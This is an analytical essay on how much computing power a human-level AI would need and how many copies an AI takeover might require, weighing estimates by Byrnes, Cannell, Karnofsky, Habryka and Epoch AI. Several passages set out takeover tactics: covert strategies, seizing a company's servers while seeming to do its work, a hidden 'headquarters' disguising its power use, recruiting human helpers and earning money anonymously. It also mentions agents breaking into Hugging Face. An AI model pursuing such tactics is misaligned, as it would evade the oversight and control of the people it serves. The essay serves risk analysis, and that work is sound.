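A computer also has to move information between its parts, which takes time and wiring. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that comparisons between computers and brains should measure this separately, in "traversed edges per second". This matters for graphics cards, which calculate much faster than they can fetch data. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has worked on both AI and graphics chips, gives typical figures in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). A high-end card can do 10¹⁵ operations per second but only about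 10¹² memory accesses. To run the card at full speed, a program has to use each number it fetches about a thousand times.

Today's AI models manage this fairly well because they consist largely of dense blocks of numbers that the card multiplies together. The brain's network is sparse, with only a small share of its connections active at any moment, and each synapse both stores its strength and does its own calculation. Cannell therefore estimates that the brain's 10¹⁴ sparse operations per second are equivalent to perhaps 10¹⁶ dense FLOP/s, a hundred times Byrnes's upper bound.

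Memory capacity may be a bigger problem. If a computer has to store the strength of every synapse, it needs something like 10 terabytes. Reading it all once at the card's 10¹² bytes per second would take ten seconds, which is far too slow for a conversation. Byrnes replied that the brain holds much less distinct information than its number of synapses suggests, perhaps 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times a second. He got this figure by assuming that about a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge found in a language model, then looking at how compactly language models store it.

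In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after considering people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who was said to know at least 9,000 books almost word for word. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so one card could not hold a mind at the new limit. Byrnes kept his original odds. People recall only a small part of what they know at any moment, so an AI might not have to read its whole memory for each thought. But he counts a mistake about memory among the likelier ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, and the memory estimate seems to be the weakest step in the argument that a single card is enough.

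### Yudkowsky's lower figure

Yudkowsky has suggested that a human-level mind could need far less computing power than this. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Byrnes quotes, he said a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he would not be surprised if human engineers could eventually do it on a home computer from 1995, though they might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close.

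Byrnes knew of no written argument for these claims and doubted the first. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which is probably too little to hold the knowledge a human-level mind needs, and it is too slow to do even a few operations on every pixel of live video. In any case, a design that takes a thousand years to find would not help an AI system trying to take over this century.

Yudkowsky's more useful contribution is a reason to distrust any estimate based on the brain. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), he compares computing power with electrical power. We know in detail how people and computers use energy, and the two are so different that nobody would estimate one's energy needs from the other's. He expects that anyone who knew how general intelligence worked would be equally unwilling to estimate an AI's computing needs from a brain's.

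An early brain-based forecast supports him. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second and predicted human-level AI by about 2010. Computers that fast existed by 2010, but nobody knew how to build human-level AI with them. *Moore's Law*, a wiki page about the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts his forecast with a later one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated that running the finished program would take 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is not wildly different from Moravec's figure, but she also counted the computation needed to train it, which she put at around 10³³ FLOP.

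### From running a mind to training one

The brain can provide a training estimate too. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s uses

10⁹ × 10¹⁴ = 10²³ FLOP to 10⁹ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁵ FLOP

in growing up and learning a profession. Cannell gives this range in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He raises it to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP for training on graphics chips, mainly to allow for their slow memory.

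AI models have already used this much computing power in training. Cannell estimated that OpenAI used about 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, and companies have trained larger models since. GPT-4 was not human-level, so a human lifetime's worth of computing was not enough with the methods of 2023. Cannell's explanation is that a brain accesses its memory between ten and a thousand times as often over thirty years as GPT-4 did in training. He expected human-level AI to need roughly as much training compute as GPT-4.

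Forecasters who start from the behaviour of language models get much larger figures. The computation needed for training is the computation per step multiplied by the number of steps, and larger models need more steps because they need more data. Yudkowsky, who rejects this approach, illustrated it with a model that takes 10¹⁶ operations per step and 10¹³ steps, which comes to 10²⁹ FLOP. In 2023, the forecaster Matthew Barnett centred his estimate for transformative AI, meaning AI that would transform the economy, near 10³² FLOP using that year's algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. In a study for Open Philanthropy of how fast AI might advance, Tom Davidson used a median of 10³⁶ FLOP for AI that could do essentially all cognitive work, assuming 2020 algorithms.

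The imaginary data centre, which does 10²⁰ FLOP/s, gives a sense of the distance between these figures:

| What the figure is for | FLOP | Time at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty years of a brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10²³ | 17 minutes |
| Thirty years of a brain at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ | 28 hours |
| GPT-4 | about 10²⁵ | 28 hours |
| Yudkowsky's illustration of scaling up | 10²⁹ | 32 years |
| Transformative AI with 2023 algorithms | 10³² | 32,000 years |
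| AI for all cognitive work with 2020 algorithms | 10³⁶ | 320 million years |

The disagreement is mostly about how efficiently an AI would learn. Byrnes points out that the brain of a competent 20-year-old engineer has done about 20 times as much computing as it does in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. The researcher Carl Shulman explains the difference by saying that a brain as large as ours would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans would have died of other causes well before then. Byrnes sees some truth in this but suspects that the brain has a different and better way of learning. If he is right, a developer who found that method could close most of the gap shown in the table.

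### How better algorithms lower the figure

Every FLOP figure assumes a certain level of knowledge about how to build AI. Davidson handles this with a quantity called effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. If algorithms improve by a factor *g* each year, a task that needs *C*₀ FLOP today will need

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. The estimates of *g* vary. Ngo cited an OpenAI analysis that found a 44-fold improvement over seven years, which is about 1.7-fold a year. Davidson wrote in 2023 that software was doubling in efficiency roughly once a year. His model used a more cautious 1.3, in case progress on existing tasks did not carry over to human-level AI.

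Over decades, these rates give very different results. Barnett's 10³² FLOP would fall to 10²⁷, or four months on the imaginary data centre, in about 17 years if efficiency doubled annually, 22 years if it improved 1.7-fold a year, and 44 years if it improved 1.3-fold. Larger data centres would shorten the wait in each case.

AI systems that do AI research could make efficiency improve much faster. Davidson expects human-level AI to increase software research effort more than tenfold and thinks superintelligence would probably follow in less than a year. If ten times the effort made research ten times as fast, efficiency would double about every five weeks. But research effort usually has diminishing returns, and experiments also need computing power.

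### Is the brain already near the limit?

A long argument in 2023 about how far the figure could eventually fall was mostly about energy. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy a computer gives off as heat when it erases one bit of information, about 0.02 electronvolts, or 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, at room temperature. A brain running on 10 watts could therefore erase at most about 3 × 10²¹ bits per second, or 30 million times the 10¹⁴ operations in Byrnes's upper bound. According to Open Philanthropy, Kaplan compared using such limits to estimating the number of fraudulent votes in an American election from the world's population. He still found them useful against the view that nobody has any idea how much computing the brain does.

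Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Nerve cells have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can carry another spike, and he saw no reason to think evolution had found the best way to compute. He inferred that someone could build a mind that uses much less energy. He also argued that a computer can do a billion steps one after another in the time a brain does about a hundred, which allows it to use methods that a brain can't.

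Cannell disagrees with nearly all of this. The brain does about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or roughly 600,000 electronvolts per operation. If the brain were a million times more efficient, each operation would take less than one electronvolt, which he considers too little for any conventional computer to perform such an operation reliably. He also thinks a purely serial computer would waste most of a modern chip, which has almost 100 billion transistors that can work at once.

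The argument matters for takeovers because Cannell concludes from it that an AI matching the brain could not rewrite itself overnight into something vastly more capable on the same hardware. In *Brain Efficiency*, an earlier essay, he reasoned that if the brain is near the practical limit, such an AI will already have used up most of the possible improvements.

DaemonicSigil replied to Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). Cannell had estimated that the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication takes a minimum of about 6,000 electronvolts, assuming that the computer represents numbers with analogue signals, as the brain does. A digital computer could in principle do it with less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit from place to place has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any energy.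 DaemonicSigil concluded that Cannell's limits came from engineering, which future inventors might improve, rather than from thermodynamics. Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, though he accepted that he should have said so more consistently. More efficient computers would have to be reversible, meaning that they could avoid erasing information, and nobody knows how to make those practical.

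Even for ordinary wires, his limit turned out to be wrong, or at least much too general. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) describes the results of a prize contest on the question. One of the four winners, spxtr, calculated that a commercial coaxial cable carrying a signal 100 metres loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's supposed minimum of about 10. Byrnes, another winner, traced the mistake to Cannell's treatment of a wire as a row of tiny tiles that copy a bit from one to the next, using energy for every copy. In a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole length almost at once, so there is nothing to copy. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became much more sceptical of them, though he described himself as a layman and gave the prizes for new technical arguments.

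Specialists differ on how energy-efficient the brain is. The physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, presumed that evolution had highly optimised the brain's energy use because the brain uses so much energy. He also said that physicists regard reversible computing as a non-starter (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020). So the brain may be very efficient for something made of cells and still be far from what physics allows.

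The number of operations a mind needs doesn't follow from either view of the brain's energy use. A chip could use a tenth as much energy per operation as the brain and still run a program that needs a hundred times as many operations. Cannell argues separately that a sudden software improvement of many orders of magnitude is unlikely, because evolution and human researchers independently arrived at similar neural networks and progress since then has been mostly smooth. He concedes that this argument is "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware.

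An AI also doesn't need to be efficient if it can be large. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, one reader objected that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* made a similar point about running costs. A server that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 10 to 20 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost one or two dollars an hour, which is cheap for the work of a skilled professional.

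Cannell answered that an AI would have to get the chips. In 2023 he counted fewer than a million high-end graphics chips in the world, which together could do about 10²⁶ FLOP per day. If training a human-level AI took 10²⁶ FLOP and each further level took ten times more, an AI that had seized every chip would still need over a week to train its successor. If training a human-level AI took only 10²⁴ FLOP, it might climb three levels in that time. Chip production has grown enormously since then, so the delays would now be shorter. The objection has also changed from a claim that the brain leaves little room for improvement to a claim about how quickly an AI could get hardware.

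### A brain in a box in a basement

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the best current case for a very low figure. In it, Byrnes defends a scenario he calls "brain in a box in a basement". He expects one gaming graphics card to be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it. He estimates that training will take a thousandth of the compute companies were using for language models in 2022.

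The AI Byrnes has in mind would not be a language model. He believes that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that companies have been making up for its absence with huge amounts of computing and research. His evidence that the core exists is the human brain. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it has changed little since our common ancestors with chimpanzees. Yet it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. People can also usually learn to control a new kind of robot within hours, without needing a new brain.

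Byrnes thinks superintelligence may be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away once researchers have a version of this design that does anything impressive. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes continued progress with language models, the same advance takes millions of person-years. Byrnes expects a full training run to take perhaps a couple of weeks, with many chips working in parallel. At his cautious figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, fitting twenty years of learning into two weeks would take about 500 graphics cards, which is well within a small company's budget. He estimates that tens of thousands of actors around the world could do this.

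One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes grants that big, profitable breakthroughs rarely go unnoticed for years. But a few simple ideas did, such as wheels on suitcases, and mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that a simple idea can take a long time to find, but not that there is one to find here. The brain shows that some efficient method exists, but people may not discover it soon, and it may not run well on a graphics card.

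Byrnes also relies on an undefended prediction that language models will never become superintelligent. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him or at least plan as if they did. In 2025 he expected language models to remain aids to researchers, much like search engines and programming tools. That expectation fits poorly with the share of Anthropic's AI research that the company says Claude now leads. If language models reach human level first, their computing needs will matter more than the brain's, at least until they help someone find a method that needs less computing power.

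A breakthrough of this kind would also make the usual rates of algorithmic progress a poor guide. In a note from July 2026, Byrnes argues that many of the efficiency gains in language models come from their dependence on large amounts of data and computing. He doesn't expect a brain-like AI to go through the same long series of improvements. Most of the reduction in required computing power would come at once, when someone found the method.

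### One mind is not a takeover

A single graphics card might be enough for a catastrophe. Byrnes thinks one or a few AIs with von Neumann's scientific ability could probably get someone to make and release a new, deadly pathogen. Causing such a release would still fall far short of gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes an AI that could take over the world by asking the reader to imagine a million enhanced copies of von Neumann that think much faster than people and share their thoughts directly. Running a million copies at ordinary human speed would take the whole imaginary data centre if each needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a hundred such data centres if each needed Cannell's 10¹⁶.

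## How many human-level minds would be enough?

Byrnes's million von Neumanns are one guess at how many minds a takeover would require. Other figures range from a hundred thousand ordinary human-level minds to ten billion. The computing power needed to run one mind is also uncertain, and the two uncertainties multiply. A hundred thousand minds at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each need 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100 chips, which many companies could buy. Ten billion minds at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each need 100 billion chips, thousands of times more than exist.

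### Defeat by numbers

Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than skilled people. By defeat he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He left aside whether AIs would want to do this and asked what would happen if they tried together. His argument relied on the number of AIs rather than on the superpowers Bostrom had relied on. He compared the AIs to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

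The headcount is large because the hardware that trained a model can then run a great many copies of it:

copy-years = training compute ÷ (running compute per second × 3.15 × 10⁷)

The last number is the seconds in a year. Karnofsky based his inputs on Cotra's report and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, needing 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. This gives

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸,

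or about 320 million copies working for a year. Karnofsky pointed out that this is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. He regarded it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. Their population might soon reach billions.

Running 320 million copies at once takes 3.2 × 10²² FLOP/s, the output of about 32 million H100s at full speed. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) estimates the world's AI chips at just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Karnofsky's calculation therefore gives a single developer about twice as much AI hardware as the whole world had then. That may be reasonable for 2036, but the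 calculation is little help in estimating what an AI could do with one company's computers today.

The result also depends on training taking a lot of compute. If Cannell is right that a human-level AI needs only about as much training as GPT-4, or 10²⁵ FLOP, the same formula gives about 3,200 copy-years. The 500 graphics cards in Byrnes's scenario would run about 500 copies. An AI that takes little compute to train has few copies at first and must get more hardware to run others. Combining Byrnes's training compute with Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies therefore counts computers that weren't used in training.

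More recent figures for one company are lower. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the same method, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expected the hardware used to train a model to run "millions of instances" of it by about 2027, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

### Coordination, access and remote work

Karnofsky assumed that people somehow keep building AIs that work together to overthrow them. He spent little time on how the AIs would organise, noting that they could simply email one another. His argument shows what 320 million copies could do if they cooperated, but gives no reason to expect that they would.

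He gave more attention to the hardware, since people could switch off the servers. He answered that the AIs would need at least one "headquarters", a place where they could safely run computers and build equipment. They might recruit people to buy property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to still do the company's work. Once established, a headquarters might have enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

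The developer may not own the computers either. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rented their computing capacity in 2026. A company that had spent its whole budget on training might not be able to pay to run the copies for a year. Investors would probably provide the money if the AI was as useful as Karnofsky supposed, but the AI would then depend on their continued support.

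The copies are also limited to what a person can do remotely. They can write software, trade shares, run a company and persuade people, but they need people or robots for physical work. Karnofsky thought they could get both. He also considered a more cautious world in which people run few human-level AIs, which Shulman described as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Karnofsky thought this world might be even more dangerous, because a single AI that broke into some servers could copy itself and start earning money with little competition for computers.

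### Ten billion minds and 100 terawatts

Cannell makes the case for a much larger number. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he worked out what it would take to run the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario, which improves itself until it is more intelligent than all of humanity and then kills everyone with tiny machines. Cannell supposed that each human-equivalent would take ten graphics processors and 10 kilowatts, and that the AI would need the brainpower of ten billion people:

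10¹⁰ minds × 10 processors = 10¹¹ processors

10¹⁰ minds × 10 kW = 10¹⁴ W, or 100 terawatts

In the same discussion, Byrnes put the total energy consumption of the United States at 3,300 gigawatts, so Cannell's AI would need about 30 times as much. Cannell concluded that nobody could build it in the near term.

He chose ten billion because he thinks an AI that can clearly overpower humanity must, "almost by definition", be more intelligent than humanity. He counts the computers and AI systems that people use as part of humanity, so he expects the threshold to rise as those tools improve.

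The definition is doubtful, because an AI has to defeat only the people who oppose it, and most human brainpower is busy with other things. Donald Hobson, another participant, observed that most people are not trying to solve the computer industry's problems but are stacking shelves, driving cars or playing games, and that a few percent of the economy goes to people fighting each other. He added that no number of average people can replace an expert at many important tasks. This makes any headcount less reliable, including a low one, because millions of copies would be of little use for a task that none of them could do.

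Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that hosted the discussion, knew of nobody who would defend the figure of ten billion. He called it at least five orders of magnitude too high, which would mean no more than 100,000 minds. He also said ten million simulated people would probably be enough, and that an AI could manage with far fewer by avoiding the waste of coordinating people through a global economy. He gave no calculation for either number, and they differ by a factor of a hundred. Another commenter, Anon User, agreed that computing power should scale much better than groups of people, which scale very badly.

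According to Byrnes, American brains use about 6.6 gigawatts, but the food system that supports them uses about 500. That is 1.5 kilowatts per person, so even Cannell's 10-kilowatt mind would use only about seven times as much energy as it takes to feed an American.

Cannell's replies make his position more moderate than the 100-terawatt figure implies. He said that power need not increase in proportion to the number of minds, and that ten billion was his guess for one point on a curve whose shape he did not know. He was thinking of the intellectual work needed to invent an entirely new and much better way of making computers, which he thought comparable to all the work behind today's chip factories. He said that taking over the world "would probably require less", and he expected power-seeking AIs to prefer covert strategies anyway.

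Cannell's figure of 100 terawatts counts against scenarios in which an AI quickly invents revolutionary hardware, but he did not estimate what a takeover requires. The figure seems high even for inventing such hardware, because only a small fraction of humanity has ever worked on chips. Those people did, however, rely on science, mining and machinery that others supplied.

### Larger minds and faster minds

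Barnett replied to Habryka's idea of a factory-sized brain by saying that training one would take far too much compute. If a human-level AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, the usual scaling laws imply that a model 10,000 times larger would take about 10³⁶ FLOP, because it also needs 10,000 times as much data. All the AI chips in the world in January 2026 would have needed two million years at full speed to train it. Ten thousand copies of the original model would need no further training. With present methods, an AI that needs more brainpower should therefore make copies, or train a model that is only somewhat larger.

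Running copies faster is more promising than adding more of them. A copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person needs roughly 50 times the computing power, so the same hardware produces about the same total amount of thinking either way. But fewer minds need to be coordinated, and work in which each step depends on the one before gets done sooner. Ten years of such work would take the fast copy about ten weeks, while adding copies at normal speed might not shorten it at all. Cannell accepts that AIs will become much smarter than people, mainly by running faster and using more power.

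AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. They would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed. The forecast assumes large efficiency gains before then, so it is weak evidence about how many minds existing hardware can run.

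### The world's hardware in minds

An AI that took over every computer in the world could still run only a limited number of copies of itself. Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, estimated the world's computing capacity at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s or more. She divided this by published estimates of the brain's computing power, which ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. At the median estimate of 10¹⁸, the world's hardware could have run 200 minds. It could have run two million at 10¹⁴, and less than a ten-thousandth of one mind at 10²⁵.

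Grace concluded that, using the median estimate of the brain's computing power, an AI that seized all the world's hardware would gain about as many minds as a company could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year. An AI that did this in 2016 would not have overwhelmed the rest of the world's activity.

The stock of AI chips in January 2026 was equivalent to 15 million H100s. Counting each H100-equivalent as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, they could do 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, about 75 times Grace's figure for computers of every kind. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about ten million of the H100-equivalents were new that year. According to Epoch AI, yearly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold each year. If that continued through 2026, another 25 million would bring the total to about 40 million by the end of the year, ignoring chips that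 had worn out.

| Running compute per mind | All computers, 2016 | AI chips, January 2026 | AI chips, end of 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 2 million | 150 million | 400 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 200,000 | 15 million | 40 million |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 20,000 | 1.5 million | 4 million |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 200 | 15,000 | 40,000 |

The number of human-level minds that the world's AI chips could run grew by a factor of about 200 in ten years. Lowering the estimate of the computing power one mind needs from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s raises that number by a factor of 10,000. If each mind needs too much computing power, even the present stock of chips can't run enough of them. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes admits that his takeover story "basically falls apart" if an AI needs 10,000 high-end processors for each robot it controls. At that ratio, the world's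 AI chips could have controlled about 1,500 robots in January 2026.

The table also assumes that chips run at full speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that chips running models achieve only 5% to 30% of their rated speed. Those rates would reduce the table's 150 million minds to between 7.5 million and 45 million.

Epoch AI's own method counts tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, rather than starting from the brain. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 in an eight-hour day, which suggests that GPT-5 was equivalent to almost 80 million people. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a human one. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work, which lowers the estimate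 to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

Dividing the same hardware by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain gives only about 100,000 simulated brains. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller, but by its own figures the gap is about 70-fold. Part of the gap arises because a simulated brain that never sleeps does the work of three people on eight-hour days. Most of the rest arises because GPT-5 needs far fewer operations to produce a word than the estimate assumes a brain needs.

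The 7 million workers can do only the tasks that AI already does well. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*). If models need more computation per task to do whole jobs, the same chips will run fewer human-equivalents than estimated from the token count.

### What one data centre could run

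Electricity gives another way to count. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* identifies Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre, and Epoch AI's ranking from September 2026 puts its capacity at about 946 megawatts. At Cannell's 10 kilowatts per mind, it could run

946,000 kW ÷ 10 kW ≈ 95,000 minds.

Cannell considered almost the same case in 2023, in another part of the same discussion. He calculated that a one-gigawatt power station could supply about a million graphics processors. He did not think such a data centre would easily disempower humanity, even with 100,000 copies of the resulting model. He also thought nobody could build it unless Nvidia's production grew about tenfold. The power and chips are now available, but the human-level software is not yet. Habryka's lower figure was also 100,000 minds, so he and Cannell disagree about what an AI could do with a data centre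 the size of Colossus 2.

This data centre could run many more minds if each needed less computing power or electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 946 megawatts would power about 850,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 8.5 million minds at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If engineers ever matched the brain's 10 watts, the same electricity would run about 95 million minds. Since 2024, the record for the largest data centre has also doubled about every ten months in power and, by Epoch AI's count, every seven months in computing capacity.

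Running Habryka's ten million minds would take 100 gigawatts at Cannell's figure of 10 kilowatts per mind, about ten times the power that all the AI chips in the world used in January 2026.

### How well copies combine

The difference between Cannell's ten billion and Habryka's ten million comes down to how well copies work together compared with people. Suppose that *M* people working together achieve *M*ᵇ times as much as one person, and that *N* copies achieve *N*ᵃ times as much as one copy. If one copy equals one person, the AI matches the people when

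*N* = *M*^(*b*/*a*).

If *M* is ten billion and copies combine as well as people do, then *b*/*a* is 1 and the AI needs ten billion copies, as Cannell supposed. With the same *M*, it needs ten million copies if the ratio is 0.7 and 100,000 if the ratio is 0.5. If the ratio is 1.1, meaning that copies combine slightly worse than people, it needs 100 billion. Nobody has measured these exponents, and a modest change in either one affects the estimate as much as the whole dispute about the brain's computing power.

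The ratio might be low because copies don't need to hire or train one another. A reader of Grace's post also pointed out that they could test new ways of working together and pass on the best ones to every copy. But copies of one model are also likely to have the same blind spots, so a million of them might all make the same mistake on a problem where a million people might try thousands of different approaches. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed some ability to organise, but there were only about 1,200 of them, and ten million is roughly 8,000 times as many.

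### Whose hardware, and whose copies

OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, about 11% of the world's AI hardware. An AI that controlled all of them could have run 17 million human-level minds if each needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but only 170,000 if each needed 10¹⁶.

Getting the rest would be difficult. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell estimated that only about 10% of high-end graphics processors were available to rent in 2023, and that renting every flagship one would have cost more than $1 million an hour. He added that the largest systems are hard to steal because people monitor them closely. Epoch AI's data centre survey covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, so a government that wanted to switch off the hardware would know where to find much of it.

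A secret headquarters would hold far fewer AIs than Karnofsky imagined. He thought a huge number could live in a relatively small space, perhaps underground. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per mind and 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, ten thousand minds need about 1.1 megawatts, and the AI might pass off that power use as an ordinary business's. Ten million need about 1.1 gigawatts, more than Colossus 2. A population that large would have to hide by pretending to work for the computers' owner, and would be in danger as soon as the owner found out.

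The AIs on the other side may matter even more. If an AI controls a share *s* of the world's hardware, and equally capable AIs that remain loyal to people run on all the rest, its copies are outnumbered by

(1 − *s*) ÷ *s*.

An AI with 11% of the hardware faces about eight loyal copies for each of its own. The amount of compute needed to run each mind doesn't change this ratio, because reducing it helps both sides equally. The AI would need better software, much better coordination or an advantage in attacking. Having more copies would not be enough if the ratio stayed the same.

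Karnofsky avoids this problem by assuming that AIs everywhere join in, including most of those people rely on for help. A balance of power between companies or governments would then give no protection, because the AIs on every side would be working together against people. His conclusion depends more on this assumption than on the 320 million copies. Without it, his calculation applies best to a period when only one developer has human-level AI.

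How much a given number of copies could achieve depends on which people they compete with. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together employ about 10,000 people, so 170,000 copies would outnumber them 17 to one and might take over the direction of AI research. As a general workforce, the same copies would number less than a tenth of the 2.1 million staff at the world's largest employer.

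## How far can intelligence make up for missing experiments, information and force?

Critics of takeover scenarios expect that an AI with millions of copies would spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish, factories to deliver and people to cooperate. If they are right, estimates of what a takeover requires are too low when they are based on computing power or the number of copies, because they assume that a takeover mainly needs thinking and leave out the scarcer inputs.

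The imaginary weapons programme described earlier had a fixed six months of waiting, but in a real project the wait depends on how many tests the design needs. Suppose a project needs *W* years of thinking at the pace of a human team, plus *n* rounds of building and testing that have to follow one another, each lasting *d* years. An AI that does the thinking *k* times faster finishes in

*T* = *W* / *k* + *n* × *d* years.

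The F-35 fighter took Lockheed Martin about fifteen years from initial design to production at scale. Suppose, for illustration, that the company spent five of those years thinking and ten on twenty half-year rounds of building and testing. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would still need about ten years. If its designs were also good enough to need only four rounds, it would take about two years. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a better thinker could manage with far fewer rounds.

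### Does more thinking speed up research?

The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, yet science has not obviously sped up. Critics take this as evidence that a shortage of researchers is not what limits science. They add that no great change in population explains the end of the Islamic Golden Age or the start of the Scientific Revolution in Europe. It is also common for several people to make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that the field already had enough researchers and lacked something else, such as better data or an idea the discovery depended on.

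The publication figures could also be explained by each discovery being harder than the last. Steady progress would then take more and more researchers, and it would have slowed if their number had stayed the same. If so, extra thinking does help, though a hundredfold increase in thinking would speed up progress by far less than a hundredfold. Simultaneous discovery is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the earlier idea that everyone was waiting for came from research too. AIs that think and communicate quickly would reach that idea sooner, but they could not get data from slow experiments any sooner.

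People who expect fast progress often cite AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. AlphaZero could learn this way because the rules of Go let it try a move and find out, with almost no time or effort, whether it led to a win. Chemists have no complete set of rules for testing their ideas this way. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a better precedent because it answers questions that used to require laboratory work. However, it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it shows how much an AI can get out of existing data, not that an AI can do without data.

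### Weapons and helpers

An AI that had finished its research would still have to build its weapons. The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. A new drug goes through years of trials. An AI planning an attack could skip the safety trials, but it would still need its pathogen to work the first time.

These examples are only a rough guide. An AI could choose weapons that are quicker to make than an aircraft carrier, such as a virus, but it might also have to hide its factories from the government, which Lockheed Martin did not have to do.

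The AI would also need people to do some of the work. Critics argue that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won their followers more through personal presence, oratory and a record of success than through intelligence. They say an AI communicating by text or video might not inspire the same loyalty. An AI that used a human front man would depend on him, and one that relied on bribes could lose access to its money if a government froze its accounts.

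Part of this objection is out of date. AI systems have beaten champion debaters at persuasion since 2022, when critics could still reasonably ask how an AI would ever learn social skills. An AI may not need loyalty either, because people who take paid work from a stranger don't have to believe in the stranger's cause. As an example of making money anonymously, AISafety.info, an introductory site on the risks of AI, cites Satoshi Nakamoto, who made billions by inventing Bitcoin without revealing who he was and didn't need to be human to do it.

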